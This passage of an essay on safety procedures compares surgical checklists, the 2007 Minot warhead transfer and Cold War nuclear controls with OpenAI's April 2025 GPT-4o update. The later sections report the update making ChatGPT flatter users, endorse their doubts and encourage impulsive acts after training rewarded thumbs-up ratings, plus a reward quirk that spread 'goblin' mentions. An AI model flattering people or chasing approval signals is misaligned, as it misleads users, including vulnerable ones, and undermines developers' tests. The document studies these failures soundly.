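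Neither study could separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes in the same months. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, came closer with a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals. The researchers drew lots for the order in which five surgical specialties would start using the checklist, three to four weeks apart, until all five had it. In this design, called a stepped wedge, the specialties still waiting are a comparison group for those already using the checklist. Randomising individual patients would not have worked well, because a team that uses the checklist in the morning will probably remember parts of it in the afternoon.

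Complications followed 19.9 per cent of operations without the checklist and 11.5 per cent of those where teams completed all three parts of it. But teams completed all three parts in only 73 per cent of the operations where they should have, and leaving out the rest overstates the checklist's benefit. The rate across all operations after its introduction was 12.4 per cent, which is still a large improvement. Patients also went home almost a day earlier on average. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, which could be chance, and nearly all of the fall was in the smaller hospital.

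The two complication rates can be used to calculate a rate of about 15 per cent for operations in which teams did only part of the checklist or none of it, which is well below 19.9 per cent. Doing part of the checklist may help, but a change in the mix of patients could produce the same difference, and orthopaedic operations did rise from 33 to 55 per cent of the total. When Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, health and the passage of time, the odds of a complication were still about twice as high without the checklist. However, the trial randomised only five specialties, and the researchers did not calculate how much patients within a specialty resemble one another, an omission that can make a result look more certain than it is.

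The most useful later summary is probably *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a systematic review of 25 studies. Only four had a comparison group running at the same time. Complications fell significantly in ten of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in four of the 18 that measured them and rose in one. The reviewers chose not to pool the results, because combining observational studies of such uneven quality could give a badly biased estimate.

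### Why the studies disagree

Selective publication probably explains part of it. Urbach and colleagues point out that thousands of hospitals have adopted the checklist, so some will have improved by chance, and a hospital that improved is more likely to publish. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting it and three had significantly more. If just those six had published their results, the checklist would have looked very effective.

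Another explanation, though only a partial one, is that Ontario's patients had less to gain. About six in ten went home on the day of their operation, compared with one in ten in the eight hospitals, and operations that rarely kill anyone leave little room for a checklist to reduce deaths. But among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, 1.71 per cent died before the checklist was introduced, close to the starting rate in the eight hospitals, and 1.58 per cent died after it. If low risk fully explained the result, these patients should have benefited clearly.

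The quality of the hospital's existing routine may matter more. A hospital that already gives antibiotics on time gains nothing from a reminder to do so. The review of 25 studies is consistent with this, since no study in a developed country found a significant fall in deaths, while three-quarters of those in developing countries did. The Norwegian trial is a partial exception, because complications fell a great deal in a rich country's hospitals.

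Ontario also introduced the checklist without requiring formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. According to Urbach and colleagues, apart from the original trial, the studies that found large effects had either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer list that followed the patient from before surgery to discharge. Training alone may not be enough. Roybal, Tsao and colleagues, in *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery*, cite a checklist-based programme in Michigan that reduced neither complications nor deaths, and they argue that success depends on whether surgeons believe in the list.

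Finally, Ontario's staff may not have done what they recorded. After June 2010 the province's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations, but no independent observers watched them use it.

### What the cameras recorded

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, filmed 45 gynaecological operations in a Copenhagen operating room fitted with permanent video and sound recording. They compared the film with the electronic record in which a nurse ticks off each of the 28 items on the hospital's version of the checklist. The table gives the average share of items that staff completed.

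| Pause | Ticked in the record | Done on video |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | 80% | 40% |
| Time out | 95% | 47% |
| Sign out | 92% | 57% |
| All three | 89% | 47% |

The team held some version of each of the first two pauses in all 45 operations, so a check only of whether they took place would have given a perfect score. Sign-out took place in 36 operations but was recorded in 42, so at least six patients' files list a sign-out that the video does not show.

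The researchers counted an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. A nurse's silent check of the oximeter would not have counted, so 47 per cent probably understates how much of the safety work got done. It does not understate how much the team communicated, since a silent check does not inform the others. Staff had also agreed to be filmed, which presumably made them more careful if it affected them at all. The study covers a single operating room, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

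Similar gaps have appeared elsewhere. Hospitals in Colorado described checklists as standard practice, but *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), which drew on 854 direct observations at ten of them, found that compliance fell short. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, observed poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the list. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological surgery by day and by night, found the form in 93 per cent of patients' files, but only 22 per cent of the forms were complete. The incomplete forms at least did not give a false impression of compliance, as the mostly ticked forms in Copenhagen did.

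False ticks are a plausible reason for Ontario's disappointing result, but nobody has shown that they caused it. The usual evidence that the checklist works when people really do it comes from a Dutch hospital, where teams completed the whole list in 39 per cent of operations and the odds of death fell only for those patients. Later papers put the fall at 77 per cent (Urbach and colleagues) or 56 per cent (the study of day and night surgery). But a team is more likely to skip a checklist when a patient is bleeding and time is short, and such patients die more often with or without one. Urbach and colleagues think that this kind of selection explains much of the difference.

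### How a checklist helps, and how it decays

The evidence is strongest for the simplest mechanism, reminding staff what to do. Staff in the eight hospitals knew about antibiotics before the study, and the hospitals had them in stock, but the checklist prompted staff to give them on time.

A forced pause gives people a moment to think about the patient together, but only if they stop. In the Copenhagen recordings, an average of 76 per cent of the people present stopped, while others went on opening instruments, putting on gloves or talking. The time-out typically lasted about 40 seconds.

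The evidence that a checklist gives junior staff permission to speak up is mixed. Haugen and colleagues expected the hospitals' safety culture to improve but found no improvement, although teams reported that they could handle complex situations better. In tests where surgeons deliberately read out a wrong detail during the time-out, their colleagues spoke up only about half the time. The pause gives people a chance to object, but they still have to be listening and willing to contradict a surgeon.

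Decay is easiest to see at sign-out, the pause at the end of the operation. The other two pauses come just before the anaesthetic and the first cut, which everybody is waiting for. No such event follows sign-out, and by then people may already be leaving or preparing for the next patient. In one Australian study, teams used the checklist at the start of 99 per cent of operations and at the end of 2 per cent.

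Length and relevance matter too. Patient Safety Solutions' *Checklist Implementation* (2018) quotes a comment from Roybal and colleagues' survey of children's surgeons: "Checklists only work if they are short." When an item never applies to a particular kind of operation, people give the same answer every day and learn to give it without looking. For *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* (2013), Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods spent 112 hours observing operating theatres in Britain and Africa. Many staff saw value in the checklist, but the researchers met some resentment of it everywhere.

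Counting ticks widens the gap between ticking and doing. If a hospital has to publish its compliance rate, a nurse who ticks a box without doing the step makes the hospital look safer than one who leaves it blank. Ticking is also quicker than doing the step. The 2012 argument predicts this kind of workaround, which needs no bad intent. The workaround also leaves managers without the information they need to fix the problem. Møller and colleagues write that their hospital learned how teams used the checklist from the electronic record, which showed nearly twice as many items done as the video did.

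Decay in checklist use can be reversed, at least for a while. ECRI (2014), an American patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised adherence from 30 to 96 per cent of operations over two years. Staff helped to rewrite the list for their own patients, and the hospital explained what each item meant and how to carry out the process. Previously, it had expected surgeons to lead the checklist but had not specified their role.

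### Known hazards

Surgeons had operated on the wrong side and left sponges inside patients many times before 2008, so the people who wrote the checklist knew from experience what to ask. Even within surgery, the checklist seems to protect only against the problems it covers. *The Creation of a Pediatric Surgical Checklist for Adult Providers* reports, from earlier studies, that the WHO checklist does not affect blood clots in the deep veins, which none of its items targets.

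An AI project could use a list like this for recurring work, such as checking the settings of a test environment or getting the approvals needed before a training run. It would catch slips there if staff carried out the steps, but it would do much less about conceptual errors. During the time-out, the surgical team confirms that it is about to perform the planned operation on the right patient, but no item covers whether the patient needs the operation. The closest item is the surgeon's account of critical and unexpected steps, which will expose a mistaken plan only if somebody else in the room knows enough to doubt it.

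Hospitals could also get a rough idea of whether their checklist was working by comparing deaths across 200,000 operations, though this took years and researchers still disagree. A company that trains a few large models a year has no such numbers, and would have little except the completed forms to judge its procedures by.

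## Nuclear weapons and the limits of rules and locks

The people who handle nuclear weapons follow much stricter rules than surgeons do. At an American bomber base in 2007, four separate crews were supposed to look at the same warhead before it flew. Inspectors visited regularly, and skipping a step could end an airman's career. This is where we should most expect procedure to make up for carelessness.

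### Six warheads on the wrong aircraft

In August 2007 the US Air Force was moving old cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Minot's staff were supposed to replace the nuclear warheads with dummy payloads first. B-52 bombers then carried the missiles in packages of six, called pylons, one under each wing. On 30 August a B-52 took off with one pylon of dummies and one whose six missiles still had their warheads, each about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody noticed the warheads were missing for over 36 hours, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

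Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads*, the Air Force's own inquiry, drew on interviews with more than 70 witnesses and found that the trouble began with a schedule. Minot's planners had first chosen two pylons, GZ203 and GZ377, but then replaced GZ203 with GZ358, which the maintenance shop prepared. Someone corrected the detailed list of jobs but not the slides that staff worked from in their meetings. The following week's slides again listed GZ203, and so did the schedule that the base commander approved. The last meeting at which anyone might have noticed the error was rushed because the building was about to lose power for planned work.

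The later checks were meant to catch slips like this. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel of Pentagon advisers, describes the sequence of checks. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012) adds detail about the aircraft's ground crew. The table combines these accounts with Raaberg's.

| Required check | What happened | Reason on record |
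|---|---|---|
| On opening the shelter, the handling crew shines a torch through a small window in each missile to read the payload label, before any other work starts | The crew had GZ203 out in about 22 minutes, although the check alone should take about 45 | Crews had started hitching up trailers during the check to save time. Members disagreed about whose job the check was, and one was new |
| Each tow driver confirms the payload before hitching up | Neither did | One said he was sure his load was dummies. Some witnesses said drivers relied on the handling crew's check |
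| The munitions controller looks up the pylon's status before allowing the move | He gave permission without looking | He said nobody had trained him to look, and his supervisor confirmed it |
| The aircraft's crew chief verifies the payloads on accepting them | He signed without checking | He had no nuclear training. Spencer and colleagues found no technical order requiring the check on a flight that staff believed was non-nuclear |
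| The radar navigator inspects every missile before take-off | The navigator looked at one, on the pylon of dummies | The navigator said crews learned to make only a spot check, and some in the squadron described this as a habit |
| The handling crew at Barksdale checks each missile | The crew did so and found the warheads | They followed the procedure |

There were other chances to catch the mistake. GZ377 had a sign on each side marking it as a dummy load and GZ203 had none, but nobody on the crew noticed the difference. In earlier years such loads had carried placards and stood among orange cones, but Minot had since cut these markings back to sheets of paper.

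One person, a supervisor in the maintenance shop, did object. When she learned that the crew was collecting GZ203, she told the handling section's assistant chief that her shop had never prepared it. He couldn't find GZ203 on his schedule, but a colleague at the shelter told him it was the wrong schedule. Another schedule and an office whiteboard listed GZ203, so he let the move go ahead without calling her back. The whiteboard entry came from the faulty slides, so it wasn't independent confirmation. Raaberg has no doubt that the supervisor would have stopped the operation if the assistant chief had called her.

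### Why so many checks failed together

Extra checks, like extra safety arguments, add much protection only if they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that five people each skip their check one time in ten, for unrelated reasons. All five would skip their checks on the same occasion once in 100,000 times. Now suppose that once in 1,000 times they all believe the load is harmless and therefore all skip their checks. The combined failure then happens roughly a hundred times as often. The belief that GZ203 held dummies was a common-cause failure of this kind, since it weakened every later check.

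Raaberg documented the skipped steps from testimony, logs and camera footage. The reasons the airmen skipped them are harder to establish, partly because several witnesses used their right to remain silent. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007), reporters pressed Major General Richard Newton for an explanation, and he answered that the airmen had lacked attention to detail, which mostly restates the failure. The Defense Science Board talked to other crews and found widespread confusion about the rules, including some people who did not take "verify" to mean a physical look. It also found that staff had simplified the work over the years without properly reviewing the risks.

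This looks like normalisation of deviance, as at NASA, because relying on a spot check does no harm as long as the paperwork is right. But no inquiry counted how often crews had skipped checks before, so it is uncertain how long the habit had lasted. All the investigators blamed a decline in attention to nuclear work since the Cold War. That is plausible, but it is an inference about two decades of policy and cannot explain why this particular crew skipped a check.

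Inspections had not exposed the problem. Minot's bomber wing had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996 and failed one, in 2003. The Air Force told the Senate committee that units could know an inspection's date 18 months ahead and that many commanders picked their best people for it. But in June 2007 a two-person crew failed an unannounced test on the same shelter checks, and its sergeant was doing the same job on 29 August. Despite this, the U.S. Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) concluded that the service's nuclear safety was "sound, but needs strengthening".

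One layer of protection did not depend on anyone's attention. The bomber's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, though in an emergency they could have dropped them without knowing they were nuclear. The Air Force told the committee that even then a release of plutonium would have been highly unlikely, because these warheads contain an explosive that resists fire and impact. After a mid-air collision over Spain in 1966, the conventional explosive in two older bombs went off and scattered plutonium over a wide area.

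The Defense Science Board recommended a signed record of serial numbers at each handover and separate storage for warheads and dummies. Separate storage resembles the simple physical precautions that Armstrong and his co-authors preferred in 2012, because a crew cannot take a warhead by mistake from a building that holds none. The Air Force had banned mixed storage until at least 1992, and Spencer and colleagues found no record of when the rule changed.

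Fixes can also wear off. General Larry Welch, who led the board's inquiry, told the senators that the military had corrected earlier deficiencies but that the corrections had not lasted. Checking helps only up to a point. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that three and a half years after Minot, a review by the same panel recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units.

### Locks whose code everyone knew

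Coded locks are meant to work without anyone's vigilance. A permissive action link is a lock on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from detonating it without the right code. According to War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, crews unlock these links before fitting the warheads to silo-based missiles. Other controls must therefore prevent an unauthorised launch from a silo, such as the panel in the underground launch centre that the crew uses to "enable" its missiles, or make them ready to accept a launch command.

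Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, argued that for years this panel was a lock in name only. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) opens with Blair asking Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, about the state of the locks on these missiles, which Blair loosely calls permissive action links. Blair (2015), his fullest case, says that until 1977 the code was eight zeros, that every crew knew it, and that their launch checklist required them to make sure the panel was set to it.

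The Air Force denied this in a document for Congress, which Blair quotes. It said that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile.

Blair bases his reply on the Air Force's own manuals. Under the 1973 edition, crews normally kept the panel's eight code switches at zero. To enable the missiles, a crew member turned a separate switch 45 degrees, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. Such a step first appears in the March 1978 edition, after new panels had arrived. According to an official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, the command needed in 1977 to remove "the launch enable code" from the launch centres. From then on the code would arrive only with an order to fire.

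The official history is the strongest evidence, because it shows that before 1977 the crews already had the code they needed. It doesn't record the code itself, and Blair's evidence that it was all zeros comes from the manuals and the memories of launch crews, including his own. He was a party to the dispute, and the Air Force may have meant something narrower by "used". But for safety, whether the code was all zeros matters less than whether it was in the room, because a secret code kept beside the panel gives no more protection against the crew than one that everybody knows.

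By Blair's account, the change came about because the Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews to save money. That meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. The two-man rule required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near nuclear weapons or their controls. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along and the Air Force had knowingly allowed it. Crews were therefore already breaking the rule when the new panel was introduced to make up for it, which is the order the 2012 argument predicts.

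Yet for years before that, if Blair is right, the organisation had bypassed its own lock. The people who set the code were responsible for safety but also had to be able to launch quickly. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, *Command and Control*, focuses on this conflict and argues that the wish for readily usable weapons overrode concern for their safety. An automated check can become ineffective in the same way when the people who control it want the work to continue.

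### The officer who doubted the computer

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computers reported an American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, and no missiles came. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds had misled the satellites' sensors.

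The outline is well established, although much of the detail comes from Petrov's own interviews and the recollections of a former commander, published after the Cold War. Petrov explained his judgement by saying that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and that ground radar showed nothing. He also said he had not been certain.

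It is less clear what would have happened if he had reported an attack. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and the officers who received his report might have waited for radar confirmation, which Russian officials have since insisted their system required. But Soviet leaders were unusually tense that month, three weeks after one of their fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. It is fair to say that Petrov reduced a serious danger, but the evidence does not establish that he prevented a nuclear war.

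The case challenges the idea that machines should carry out most steps. A program that passed on every alarm the computers rated as reliable would have reported an attack. If the later steps had also been automatic, the Soviet Union would have launched a retaliatory strike over a false alarm caused by sunlight. Petrov used knowledge that was not in the alarm, such as what a real attack would probably look like.

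Some arithmetic shows why this knowledge was so valuable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a real attack comes on one night in 100,000 and the satellites raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Over 100,000 nights there will be about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an alarm is genuine only about 1 per cent of the time. Designers could put that calculation into software, along with a rule that radar must confirm the launch. The objection is therefore strongest against a program that acts on a single source, and weaker against automation in general. But the designers would have had to anticipate the problem, and nobody seems to have foreseen that clouds could cause a false alarm.

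The case for automation is strongest for steps that block something dangerous and weakest for steps that start something irreversible. A launch lock that wrongly stays shut weakens deterrence but kills nobody directly, while a program that launches on a false alarm causes the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

Petrov's story can also make safety seem to depend on brave people ignoring procedure, but the navigator at Minot departed from procedure too, and was wrong. Praising one and blaming the other only because of how things turned out would be outcome bias. A better reason to treat them differently is that Petrov weighed evidence against the alarm, while the navigator skipped the step that would have produced evidence.

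### Can an organisation be disciplined enough?

Two schools of thought disagree about how far good organisation can prevent accidents like these. Dietterich (2018) summarises both for AI researchers in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are both complex, so that failures combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to step in. A new safeguard in such a system is one more part that can fail or mislead people.

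The other school studied aircraft carriers, power grids and nuclear plants that had avoided serious accidents for long periods, and called them high-reliability organisations. Dietterich lists five traits that researchers found in them. These organisations worry about failure and study near misses. They seek several interpretations of an event before settling on one. A small group always closely watches operations. Teams practise dealing with surprises, and anybody can raise an alarm and stop the work.

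Minot had little of this. The maintenance supervisor raised an alarm, but the work continued and nobody told her why. Raaberg found that staff "all assumed the other was doing their job", so the extra checks may have made each person less careful. The slow pace of events points towards the high-reliability account. The missiles sat on the airfield overnight, and any one of several people could have found the warheads with a torch. Perrow's theory concerns fast, confusing failures, whereas this was a simple one that disciplined staff could have caught.

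In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the record of American nuclear forces. This was a hard test for Perrow's normal-accident theory because the Strategic Air Command had strict discipline, constant training and layers of backup, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan nevertheless found a series of close calls, and he concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

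Two of his cases show how a safeguard can create danger. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the takeoff alarm instead, and pilots headed for the runway in nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them. In 1968, a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland while watching the early-warning radar there, so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a breakdown in communications. If one of its bombs had exploded and destroyed the radar, the bomber would have produced the same signs of attack it was there to check.

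Sagan also doubted that organisations learn well from near misses, because people who fear punishment hide mistakes and commanders prefer good news. The aftermath of Minot gives his view some support. The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily suspended 90 people from nuclear duties, so an airman elsewhere who noticed a similar mistake would have had reason to keep quiet.

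High-reliability researchers replied that Sagan had overstated their position. In a 1994 exchange over the book, Todd La Porte, one of the school's founders, objected that he and his colleagues had never promised accident-free organisations. They had asked how a few organisations performed much better than expected. On this reading the two theories are compatible, because discipline can make accidents rarer even if it cannot eliminate them.

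Both theories can explain the same events. A near miss can be evidence that the system caught its own mistake or that luck prevented a disaster. Blair sees a sign of danger in an Air Force list, obtained under freedom-of-information law, of nearly 1,500 incidents involving nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. A high-reliability theorist might reply that a good organisation reports many small failures. The total cannot settle the matter without knowing how many incidents went unreported and how close any of them came to disaster.

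Dietterich applies the high-reliability view to AI. He wants people to deploy AI in risky settings only where the surrounding organisation can be highly reliable, and he suggests that AI systems monitor their human teams for overconfidence or complacency and have the power to halt operations. He offers no evidence that a machine could detect these things reliably, and the same question remains open for learned reviewers. The Minuteman panel also suggests that a system able to halt work will frustrate people under pressure to finish it, who may be the same people who decide how sensitive it is.

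## OpenAI's April 2025 update, released despite testers' doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI put an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, through all its usual checks, unlike the airmen at Minot, who skipped theirs. Once released, the update made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Much of the record comes from OpenAI itself, which published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Willison (2025), who had criticised the first post as thin, likened the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. Two New York Times reporters, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), later added employees' recollections in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff, many of them anonymous.

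The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of unearned praise. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI was more worried that the new version also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, because some of its 500 million weekly users might be in a fragile state. Late on Sunday, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

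### What changed in training

OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of data and trains it further on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the kind of answer that scores highly more likely. Some signals reward correct answers, while others reward safe answers or ones that users like, so the weight that staff give each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

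The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

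An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal rates an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the users' signal rates the flattering answer 3 points higher. With 90 per cent of the weight on the main signal, the honest answer wins by 0.6 points:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6

If one change moves 10 per cent of the weight to the users' signal, the honest answer still scores 0.2 higher. If a second change moves another 10 per cent, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher, and training starts to favour flattery. Testing either change alone would have shown honest answers still scoring higher.

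### Four kinds of check

Before releasing an update, OpenAI put it through four kinds of check. The table combines the company's description with what employees told the New York Times.

| Check | What staff did | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on the tests of behaviour |
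| Expert hands-on checks | Spent long periods talking to the model and judged whether it seemed helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's written principles | Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style |
| Safety tests | Looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do, and checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A bad result could block the release | OpenAI mentions no failure, and employees said the shortlisted versions were among the highest scorers |
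| Small live trial (an A/B test) | Gave some users the new version and compared ratings, preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |

None of these checks tested for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's published principles for its models, the Model Spec, discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying related matters such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI did test for some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

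The live trial was a weaker check than it looked. Staff studied thumbs-up ratings, among other results, in such trials, and they had just trained the model to earn those ratings. A model trained this way will do well on them whether or not its answers are good. The assumption that people like good answers best therefore weakened both the training and the test of its results. This was a common-cause failure, like the one at Minot caused by the belief that the missiles carried dummies.

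### Why the company went ahead

The update had good results, but some experienced testers had a bad feeling about it, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. It released the update because trial users had liked it, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing of this update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed flattery in that channel but never recorded it as a formal finding. But staff could have designed a quick test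 for a named problem, and the people making the decision could learn very little from the word "off".

Positive outcome bias is one possible explanation. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it made little effort to announce it. However, nobody has published the forecasts staff made beforehand, and a single forecast that proves too hopeful is not evidence of a bias.

OpenAI's own account more directly supports a second explanation, that staff trusted measurements over testers' impressions. This may have been reasonable at the time. If testers had felt the same unease about earlier updates that caused no trouble, discounting it made sense, and condemning the decision only because users hated the result would be outcome bias. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had raised such doubts before.

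The missing test also points to a conceptual error. The release plan assumed that the existing tests covered the behaviour that mattered and that users' immediate approval was a good guide to quality, and both assumptions proved wrong. But the gap in the tests explains only why the numbers looked good, not why the testers' impressions carried so little weight.

The company also had commercial reasons to go ahead. By April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT. Someone who cared about that figure might have recognised the flattery and accepted it to keep users returning, which would be a choice rather than a misjudgement.

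Several of these explanations may be true at once, and the public record isn't enough to tell which. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters say what staff believed before the release or how sure they were.

### The version that came back

Withdrawing the update did not solve the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already complained that "the last couple of" updates made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Engadget, *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, 2025), and the late March version that OpenAI went back to was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

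OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the restored version, but later acknowledged that such instructions affect a model's answers less than training does. So the rollback undid the latest and worst step but left some of the earlier drift in place. Altman and other leaders had had a first sign of trouble in March, when people wrote to say that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

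Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases, and a crisis during a conversation does not prove that the chatbot caused it.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In its second post, OpenAI announced several changes to the way it releases models:

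- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even if staff could not measure them precisely and the live trial looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process, and staff would improve the offline tests and live trials.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
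- The company would tell users about even subtle updates and include the known limitations.

The evidence is best for the sycophancy tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard GPT-5 model 0.052. In an early live trial, sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. If that score and the test measured flattery in much the same way, the test could miss the same forms of flattery that the training had missed.

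Outside researchers have since found improvements too. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These findings concern vulnerable users more than everyday flattery, but they don't depend on OpenAI's own scoring.

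In October 2025 OpenAI said it would also add emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the baseline safety tests for future models. The following month, in its safety report on GPT-5.1, OpenAI listed both as part of the review before release. Willison found the report frustrating because it gave almost no detail about what the tests contained.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise to let concerns about behaviour stop a launch, because testing a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a bad result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new tests of the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, and the results could block wider use inside the company. OpenAI also stopped a planned release in September 2026 over a model's behaviour, according to press reports. Both decisions arose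 from worries about unsafe actions by models, so neither shows what the company would do about an unpleasant personality that users like. The promise to give hands-on testing more weight is nearly impossible to check from outside, since the public seldom hears about updates that staff held back.

Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" because of competition and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included the goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Pressure also came from some users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, the company tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry, and finally withdrew it on 13 February 2026.

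### A fault that no step covered

OpenAI's staff apparently did all the steps, unlike the nurses in the Copenhagen operating room, who ticked steps that nobody had done. The fault got through because none of the steps required anyone to look for it. Automating the procedure would not have helped, since a program that released any update with good enough scores would have released this one. The only check that picked up anything was the least precise of the four, which relied on experienced people's impressions.

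A test for flattery protects only against flattery, and the next fault may be different. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's answers. Staff eventually traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. The signal tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins, and the habit had spread to answers that didn't use that personality.

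No failing test revealed the problem. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff examined its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked them to include that word. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, and that model had the habit too.

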